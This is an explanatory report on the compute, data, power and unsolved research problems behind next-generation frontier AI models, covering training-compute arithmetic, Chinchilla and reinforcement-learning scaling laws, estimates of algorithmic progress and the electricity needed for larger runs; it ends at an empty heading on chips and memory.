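# Unresolved technical problems and compute needs for next-generation frontier AI models

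## What a next-generation model is and what it takes to train one

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the leading GPT models from OpenAI, Claude models from Anthropic and Gemini models from Google DeepMind. Each is a neural network, which uses a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training finds good values for these parameters. A next-generation model is one that its developer intends to be a clear advance on current models, usually through a new base model, more computing power or a new training method.

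Before each generation, developers have fewer chips and less electricity than they would like, and they face unsolved research problems. To estimate when the next model will come, outsiders have to judge how severe each of these limits is, and the companies publish little that would help.

### From experiment to release

Researchers begin by testing changes to the data or design on small models, then check whether any gain holds in larger ones. Finding out whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of computation, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power in AI. Finally, researchers do rehearsals, called "derisking runs", for the main training run.

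Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the data for Gemini 3 Pro included web pages, code, images, audio and video, which the company first deduplicated and filtered for quality and safety. Pretraining produces a base model, which holds most of the knowledge the finished product will have but does not yet follow instructions well.

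Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Scores are easiest to get in bulk when a program can check the work, for example by running tests on code. These scores are called verifiable rewards. Most language models used to get about a hundred times more computing in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found RL techniques that teach a model to reason at length before answering and that keep improving results as developers put more computing into them.

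Safety testing overlaps with training. Google DeepMind evaluated Gemini 3 Pro throughout its training, had specialists from outside the development team attack it ("red teaming"), and compared it with the company's critical capability levels, which are thresholds for serious help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. The model reached none of these levels, though it did reach the early-warning threshold for cybersecurity. Developers may then release a model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name went first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, with paying subscribers to follow within days. After release, the model must be run for its users, which is called serving, for as long as it has any.

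### Why the version number is a poor guide

A new model name can mean that the developer has pretrained a base model from scratch, or has done more RL or fine-tuning on an existing one. It can also mean that the developer has applied a new method to either an existing base model or a new one.

Google's numbering comes close to tracking this, at least in one family. Gemini 3 Pro is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and every later member of the family builds on it, as Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms. Further training can still greatly improve a model in one area while barely changing it in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 77.1% for the further-trained model, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. But both models scored 26.3% on a long-document test at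 one million tokens, and the newer model scored half a point lower on one test of image understanding.

OpenAI's version numbers are harder to interpret. Earlier whole-number steps each brought a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, claims that o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series rest on base models from the era of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this, according to the Chinese financial news site that reported the claim (华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*).

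GPT-5.5 is numbered as a half-step, but OpenAI apparently trained a new base model for it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as "a new base, as a new pre-train", as quoted in Thompson's *GPT-6* (2026), a running collection of news about OpenAI's models. The Next Web reported the same in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. At the launch, Brockman spoke of "a new class of intelligence", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). About a month before Astra's launch, The Information reported that OpenAI had not decided whether to call it GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7 (also reproduced in Thompson). Since the name was still undecided that late, readers can't infer much from it about how the model was trained.

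### Counting compute

It is more useful to ask what a developer trained, how, and with how much computing. Computing is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Research compute is what a company uses for experiments and trial runs. Inference compute is what it uses to run a trained model, either for users or to generate attempts during RL. Inference during RL therefore also counts as training compute.

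The reported size of a training run covers only part of the compute a next-generation model needs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of research and development compute spending at the three companies they could examine. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that inference over a model's lifetime will probably use about as much compute as training did.

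What counts as training compute is partly a matter of convention, so two honest estimates for the same model can differ by a lot. European law puts extra duties on models above a compute threshold, and an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out what to count. The guidelines include compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count. The guidelines exclude exploratory research, safety evaluations, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one. Epoch AI treats a very similar case, in which a large model writes training data for a small one, as an open question.

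For the plainest kind of model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5e22 FLOP (75 followed by 21 zeros). A run of 5e26 FLOP, several thousand times larger, could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 83 trillion tokens.

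The approximation breaks down for many current models because they are sparse. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. For such models, N has to be the number of active parameters. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, setting N to the total makes the estimate ten times too high. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists neither the total nor the active parameter count.

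6ND also underestimates compute for very long inputs, because it omits the work of comparing tokens with one another. According to the Commission's footnote, the formula is safe when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. As worded, this test excludes almost nothing, since even a million-token input sets the threshold at about 83,000 parameters and frontier models have billions. The usual version of the rule uses the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) instead of its parameter count, and a frontier model can fail that test with a million-token input.

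Compute is harder to estimate for RL. Generating an attempt requires only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training on any of the generated tokens takes additional compute. A single token count D can't cover both steps, and outsiders rarely know how many attempts the developer generated or discarded.

### From FLOP to days and megawatts

The other way to count training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieve. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

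Take the run of 5e26 FLOP and give it 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation:

- 100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 = 4e19 FLOP per second for the whole cluster
- 5e26 ÷ 4e19 = 12.5 million seconds
- 12.5 million ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 145 days

That is about 14.5 million chip-days, or 347 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the compute would cost roughly $520 million to $1 billion.

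These inputs are all plausible. The chip is close to Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second according to the Commission. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Brockman calling Astra OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

Utilisation is the weakest assumption in this estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, on a version of the H100 with weaker memory and connections. At 25%, the same run takes 231 days. They assume lower utilisation for RL, but their article is inconsistent, giving 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, 5e26 FLOP would take the cluster 579 days. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects the pace of the field to discourage much longer ones. A developer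 facing a 579-day run would want 400,000 chips instead.

A chip count converts to power more directly. Thompson calculates that 100,000 H100s, at 700 watts each, draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) multiplies chip power by 1.5 to cover cooling and other systems, which gives 105 megawatts here. That multiplier is on the high side for a large modern data centre. Epoch AI likewise put the largest runs at over 100 megawatts.

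Newer chips draw more power. Infobae's own calculation uses Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips and draw about 140 kilowatts. With the same factor of 1.5, each chip needs 2.9 kilowatts, and 100,000 chips need about 290 megawatts. Newer chips also do more work per second, so the example run would need fewer of them or would finish sooner. Doubling the number of chips at best halves the length of the run, and it doubles the power the site has to supply from the first day.

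### Why a planned model may not arrive

Sometimes a developer knows how to improve a model but can't get enough compute. In other cases, more compute would not help because nobody knows a method that produces the missing ability. A method can also work but produce a model that is not yet safe or reliable enough to release. The Next Web reported that OpenAI delayed API access to GPT-5.5 for more safety work. What counts as safe enough is partly a decision. Google DeepMind, for example, released Gemini 3 Pro even though it describes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, as "still an open research problem".

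In practice these reasons overlap, as GPT-5 shows. Epoch AI estimates that the new RL techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The numbers are rough and the saving varies by benchmark, but a better method clearly replaced a great deal of compute.

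OpenAI could have built a still better model by applying the new method to one as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it did not because it lacked either the compute and time for the necessary experiments or the training data, and competitors were pressing. The better method reduced the compute needed for the final training run, but learning how to use it took compute too. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Since improving the method itself required compute, it makes little sense to ask which of the two limited GPT-5.

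Scale can also turn a method that fails into one that works. According to *AI in 2030*, many researchers had expected that models would need to make better use of computing when answering, but RL for reasoning worked only once the underlying models had grown large enough. Epoch AI says nobody knows which of the remaining faults, such as invented facts or poor use of long documents, more scaling will fix and which need a new idea. Fixing safety problems also adds to compute needs, since it usually requires more training and testing on chips that would otherwise be used for other work.

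Forecasters have to combine several kinds of evidence about next-generation models, and errors in any of them can carry over into the forecast. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, can estimate the compute needed for the next step along a known path. Estimates of power and chip supply give an upper bound on the size of that step. Company records show what developers bought and how they divided it, but usually late and for only a few firms. Experiments can show that a method works, though mostly on models well below the frontier. The best evidence of which limit stopped a model is a past delay, provided the company was candid about the cause. Developers' own statements draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, but developers have a lot of money at stake in how others receive those statements.

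## What scaling laws say the next step requires

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A confident wrong guess therefore produces a high loss. Developers average the loss over text the model was not trained on. With natural logarithms, an average loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

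A scaling law is a formula that predicts this loss from the size of a training run. Researchers train many small models, fit the formula to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a bigger run. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI used this method to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

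The best-known formula dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and used the results to design a larger one, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. A/N^a is the error that remains because the model is too small to hold every pattern in the text, and B/D^b is the error that remains because it was trained on too little text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) interprets E as a floor that comes from the data and the prediction task. A writer could have finished most sentences in several ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer picked. More compute can remove only the loss above E, which is called the reducible error.

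### What ten times more compute buys

With a fixed budget and C ≈ 6ND, a developer who makes the model 1% bigger has to train it on about 1% less data. The size term then falls by a% of its value and the data term rises by b% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

So the two terms stay in a fixed ratio however large the budget gets. Combining this with N × D = C/6 gives (∝ means "is proportional to"):

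- N ∝ C^(b/(a+b))
- D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))
- L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

To get a number out of this you need the constants, and the ones Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours off a published chart, and found that the formula as printed fitted them poorly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the constants too much. The faulty fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected fit agrees with Chinchilla:

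L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The compute exponent ab/(a+b) is then 0.178. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, a cut of about 34%. The developer uses that compute to make the model 3.3 times as large and train it on 3.1 times as much data. With the original constants, the cut would have been 30%. Halving the reducible error takes about 49 times as much compute.

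Most of the loss is irreducible, so cutting the reducible error by a third lowers the total only slightly. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Ten times more compute lowers the loss to 1.921, a fall of under 3%. Two more tenfold increases lower it to 1.886 and then 1.863, leaving a reducible error of 0.046. The last of these runs would use slightly more compute than the earlier 5e26 FLOP example.

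That last figure is doubtful because Besiroglu and colleagues give E, the floor, a standard error of 0.03, which is nearly as large as the predicted distance to it. The models used for the fit had up to about 16 billion parameters and were trained on up to about 500 billion tokens, so the largest run used at most about 5e22 FLOP. Applying the formula to a frontier run means extrapolating ten-thousandfold in compute. A developer can get a better estimate by fitting a new curve to its own recent models, but outsiders don't have that data.

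### How the law has held up

Scaling laws for language models go back to 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues later advised growing the model and its training data together. Researchers have since traced much of the disagreement to details such as whether to count embedding parameters, which turn input tokens into numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis in several ways and confirmed their advice on how to split compute.

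The advice on how to split compute is better supported than the shape of the loss curve far beyond the data. Many studies leave out E, the loss floor, and fit a plain power law to the whole loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* surveys these studies and finds that nearly all report an exponent of about 0.05, which would cut the total loss by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives a cut of under 3% for the same increase at Chinchilla's own scale. The two kinds of formula can agree well on small models, whose loss is still far above the floor, and then diverge at the scale of the next generation.

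Work from 2026 has tried to improve the formula and to explain it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining model size and data, which extrapolates better in most of the reported tests. The gain depends heavily on which training runs are available. With a full grid of models, the error on distant predictions fell only from 2.46 to 2.32, but with a sparser L-shaped selection it fell from 9.82 to 1.57.

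*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the way these networks learn fixes the exponents. In its account, the loss falls with the one-third power of training time and in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth, and these exponents also fit the Chinchilla data. If width and depth grow together, the parameter count grows as the cube of either, so a and b are both one third. Ten times more compute would then cut the reducible error by 32%, close to the corrected fit. If that is right, better methods can lower the loss at a given amount of compute but can't increase the exponents.

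### Lower loss and useful abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can finish a hard task. A model can get better at predicting commas, names and stock phrases without getting better at proofs. It can also get much better at a hard task through a small change in how it predicts a few decisive tokens.

Long tasks make the relation between loss and task success more uneven. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Steady improvement per step therefore barely changes the completion rate for a long time, then raises it sharply. Nobody has a formula that converts loss into the success rate per step, so the scaling law doesn't predict when the sharp rise will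 happen.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are closer to what users want. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores usually improve predictably with compute once a model does better than chance. Scores below that point give no trend to extrapolate. The relation between compute and scores is also weak across different developers' models. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, training compute accounts for only about 45% of the variation in scores.

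GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling trend predicted and still disappointed. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on a set of hard maths problems, which Epoch AI considers roughly the gain to expect from its extra compute. OpenAI then quietly retired it, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Each step along a scaling curve costs ten times as much as the last, and customers compare models on price and results, so it doesn't help them that the improvement was predictable.

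A high benchmark score can overstate how useful a model is. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

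### The supply of text

The formula requires about three times as much data for every tenfold increase in compute. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, so the text must eventually run short.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that public human-written text comes to about 300 trillion usable tokens (90% confidence interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and projects that training runs will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a 5e28 FLOP training run, which the paper projected for 2028. Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* gives a similar range and projects that developers could plausibly exhaust the stock before 2027.

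The date when training text runs out depends partly on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so developers often "overtrain", using far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that overtraining by a factor of 5 would bring the date forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 to 2025. The trillion-parameter model described earlier, trained on 83 trillion tokens, would already use over a quarter of the central estimate of available text.

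In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock fivefold after learning that carefully filtered web pages can be better than books and papers. They raised it by another factor of 2 to 5 after learning that models can train on the same text several times with little harm.

### Repeating text and making more of it

The second of those corrections has become less secure. It rests on a 2023 result, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises as showing that up to about four passes through the data are nearly as good as fresh text, with real gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the four-pass rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio. Under its formula, the recommended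 number of passes falls as models get bigger or more overtrained, and frontier models tend to be both. If repeated passes weren't counted at all, the 300 trillion tokens would shrink to between 60 and 150 trillion. But *Bridging*'s finding is an extrapolation, so it isn't strong enough to replace the larger number.

Repeating data too many times harms the model, because it starts memorising its examples. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this to the formula and conclude that past some point a developer should use the compute for a bigger model instead. They also find that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training, cuts the penalty by about 70%.

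Making the model bigger without adding data also has a limit. Under the corrected fit, when compute is split optimally between model size and data, the data term makes up 49% of the reducible error. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same data could remove only the other 51%, about the same reduction as using 56 times more compute with the optimal split. Villalobos and colleagues get a similar result from the original fit, with gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before a plateau.

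In practice the gain may be smaller. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the Chinchilla formula can't represent a model that performs worse because it is too big for its data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found this effect with 200 million tokens of text, where a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Both models had far more parameters than tokens, which no frontier developer would choose, so the result shows a limit of the formula more than it predicts how the next model will perform.

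Synthetic data, text that models write for training, may matter more than either of these. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* treats paraphrases of existing text, and text from another model, as ways to spend extra compute on the same underlying data. Models could produce a large volume of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or roughly 37 trillion a year.

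Synthetic tokens may not teach a model anything. A model can only write what it has already learned to write, and paraphrasing adds no new facts. But in maths and code, a program can throw out the wrong answers, so what remains is better than the model's usual output. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow areas like these. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of attempts when it trained its reasoning model R1.

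Images, audio and video could increase the public stock of training data tenfold or more, though nobody knows how much a token of video helps a model write software. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of data probably won't stop compute from growing before 2030. That seems reasonable, but it only means developers will probably have enough data to keep using their chips. Whether a trillion synthetic tokens lower the loss as much as a trillion human ones is still unknown, and the Chinchilla formula can't be used to predict this because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to ordinary text.

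### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

RL needs its own curve, because a score has a ceiling and a model can't pass more than 100% of its tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, propose an S-shaped one. With some symbols changed to avoid a clash with the earlier formula, it is:

R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^k)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R0 is that share at the start, and Rmax is its ceiling. C is RL compute, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With k at 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, tripling the compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50% of its possible gain to 90%, and compute beyond that adds very little.

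The researchers used over 400,000 GPU-hours to test this, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals during training. They then fitted the curve to the early part of each run to see if it predicted the rest. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results up to 45,000.

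*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that RL training recipes have different performance ceilings, and that a recipe that looks better in a short run can end up worse in a long one. Many common techniques only made the model reach the same ceiling faster. The larger base model beat the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, so RL hasn't removed the reason to pretrain bigger models.

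It is unclear how far this carries over to frontier training. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, while the earlier example of a frontier run used 347 million chip-hours, although the chips in the RL study were faster. The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The researchers also saw gains on a separate maths competition, but they left open the broader question of generalisation and the study of RL on tasks where a model acts over many turns.

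Newer results also cast doubt on how informative the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only beyond the reach of most training budgets. Before that point, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the data just as well as a curve that levels off, and both fits were almost perfect. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, and less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues likewise checked their predictions over a factor of two or three. A developer planning ten times more RL would have little evidence for choosing between a formula that predicts a plateau and one that predicts steady gains.

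### Thinking time and Ord's argument

A reasoning model can also do better without further training if it writes more tokens before it answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on a maths competition, one against RL compute and one against thinking time. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to go from 20% to 80%.

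Ord checked this against a later OpenAI chart that covers both o1 and its successor, o3. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, a thousandfold during o1's training and a further tenfold during o3's. He also combined this rate with older estimates of how pretraining trades off against thinking time. By his estimate, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly one GPT generation, would take about a million times more RL compute.

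Ord argues that scaling up RL still looked worthwhile because it started from almost nothing. If RL compute goes from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in late 2025 that there was room for perhaps one or two more such increases. After that, developers would depend on having models think for longer, which takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

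*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL* offers a reason for the weak returns. Late in pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits of new information from each token. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, it gets at most 1 bit per attempt, and an attempt may run from 10,000 to a million tokens. Ord qualifies this comparison, since partial scores could supply more than 1 bit, and learning whether a program works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a forum comment. He expects RL to make models much better at the tasks developers choose to train on, but with less of the broad, unplanned improvement that pretraining brought.

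The information argument does not by itself explain why RL's scaling curve would have a shallower slope. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, the curve of scores against the logarithm of compute would move to the right, but its slope would stay the same. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less informative as training went on. That could well happen, since attempts get longer as the model improves.

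Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer answers, but disputes the rest of Ord's argument. It objects that he estimated his slopes from only a few points, on a chart without numbers on the axis. The objection about the axis is weak, because Ord also found a version of the chart with relative numbers. The objection about the few points is fair, and so is Epoch AI's point that better RL methods can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a standard method. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

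Epoch AI adds that longer thinking gets cheaper over time. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. This helps people who want last year's abilities, but a developer pursuing new ones still pays the full price first.

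Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is consistent with both sides of the argument, because Ord never denied that the early gains were large and took little compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about how long a task models can complete, also predicts that the fast pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The index shows no such slowdown yet, but its scores also reflect everything else that developers changed.

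### How fast methods improve

All of these curves assume that the method stays the same, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute. Estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3x a year, based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score. It uses only open models, so that competition between companies doesn't distort prices, and divides out the falling cost of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, and with a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The first estimate is about running models and the second is about training them, so their agreement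 is weaker evidence than it looks.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher figure of around 6x. It puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, so training compute can be compared at equal ability over a longer period.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach each level of an index of benchmark scores fell. The median across levels was 16x a year, while an average with subjective weights was 60x. Both figures come from the same data, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of average. The author expected about 20x for the coming year, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

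| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models at equal scores | 3x | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute at equal ability on a combined scale | 6x | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | Training compute at equal index scores | 16x | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Same | 60x | 7 months |

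Part of the gap comes from what each estimate counts as a better method. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. A small model that learns from a large model's answers can reach a high score with very little training compute of its own, and an estimate that leaves out the large model's compute will count the difference as progress. Developers also tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks MIRI's approach gives too high an answer for reasons like these, and that estimates from pretraining alone are too low.

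The lower estimates are probably the better guide for the next frontier model. MIRI's figure describes catching up, in which a developer reaches a level that someone else has already shown to be possible and may even learn from the other model's outputs. The first developer to reach a new level has neither advantage. The range of estimates still makes forecasting difficult. If training compute keeps growing at about its recent rate of 4.5x a year, the combined effect of more compute and better methods is 13.5x a year under the lowest estimate and 270x under the highest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that debates about when general AI will arrive depend enormously on how fast methods improve.

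### When more compute is not enough

A scaling curve describes one training recipe, and its ceiling may be specific to that recipe. Khatri and colleagues trained a model whose pass rate seemed likely to level off at 52% however long they trained it. When they computed the network's last layer with higher numerical precision, the ceiling rose to 61%. Both curves fit the data well, but nothing in the first showed that rounding errors, or any other obstacle, were limiting the model.

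The same uncertainty applies to abilities that current models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, ten times more compute may start to raise the score, or no amount of compute may help until somebody invents a new method. Continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training, may need a new method. The loss formula can't show whether it does, because the formula describes a model whose training has ended. Similarly, pretraining curves from before 2024 accurately predicted how much better the next base model would be at predicting text, but they did not predict how much RL would soon add to that model's abilities.

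## Estimates of the power, chips and memory available for larger training runs

A scaling law estimates how much compute a better model would need. Whether anyone can get that much depends on how many chips factories can make, how much memory they can attach to them, and how much electricity data centers can get. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated these limits in August 2024. The largest training runs then used about 5e25 FLOP, and that figure had been growing about 4x a year. Six more years at that pace would bring it to 2e29 FLOP. The study concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the first constraint on a larger one, followed by chips. More than two years have passed since then, long enough to check parts of the study.

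### Power for one run

The study starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With its share of the servers, network and cooling, each chip needs 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times bigger, but the study expected savings:

- chips that do 4x as much work per watt by 2030, at an improvement of 28% a year
- a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the work per watt again
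- runs that last 3x as long, or 216 days instead of 72

Together these give a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 megawatts is about 6 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts). Aluminium smelters, which are among the industrial sites that use the most power, draw around 1 GW.

The study estimated that a single campus would likely have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The estimate drew on company plans, on what utilities said they could connect, and on Northern Virginia, where nearly 300 data centres shared about 5 GW. NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that 5 GW would be hard to place.

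Spreading a run over several campuses lets a developer use more power. The study estimated that US data centres had a total capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary uses such as web services and cloud storage would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the biggest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get 8 GW.

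This estimate is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. If total capacity grows 10% a year, the bottom of the study's range, AI would have 11 GW and the largest run about 3 GW. At 30%, the top of the range, AI would have 133 GW and the largest run 35 GW. The study's range for one run is 2 to 45 GW, or 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, and most of the hundredfold spread in FLOP comes from assumptions like these.

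### Chips and memory

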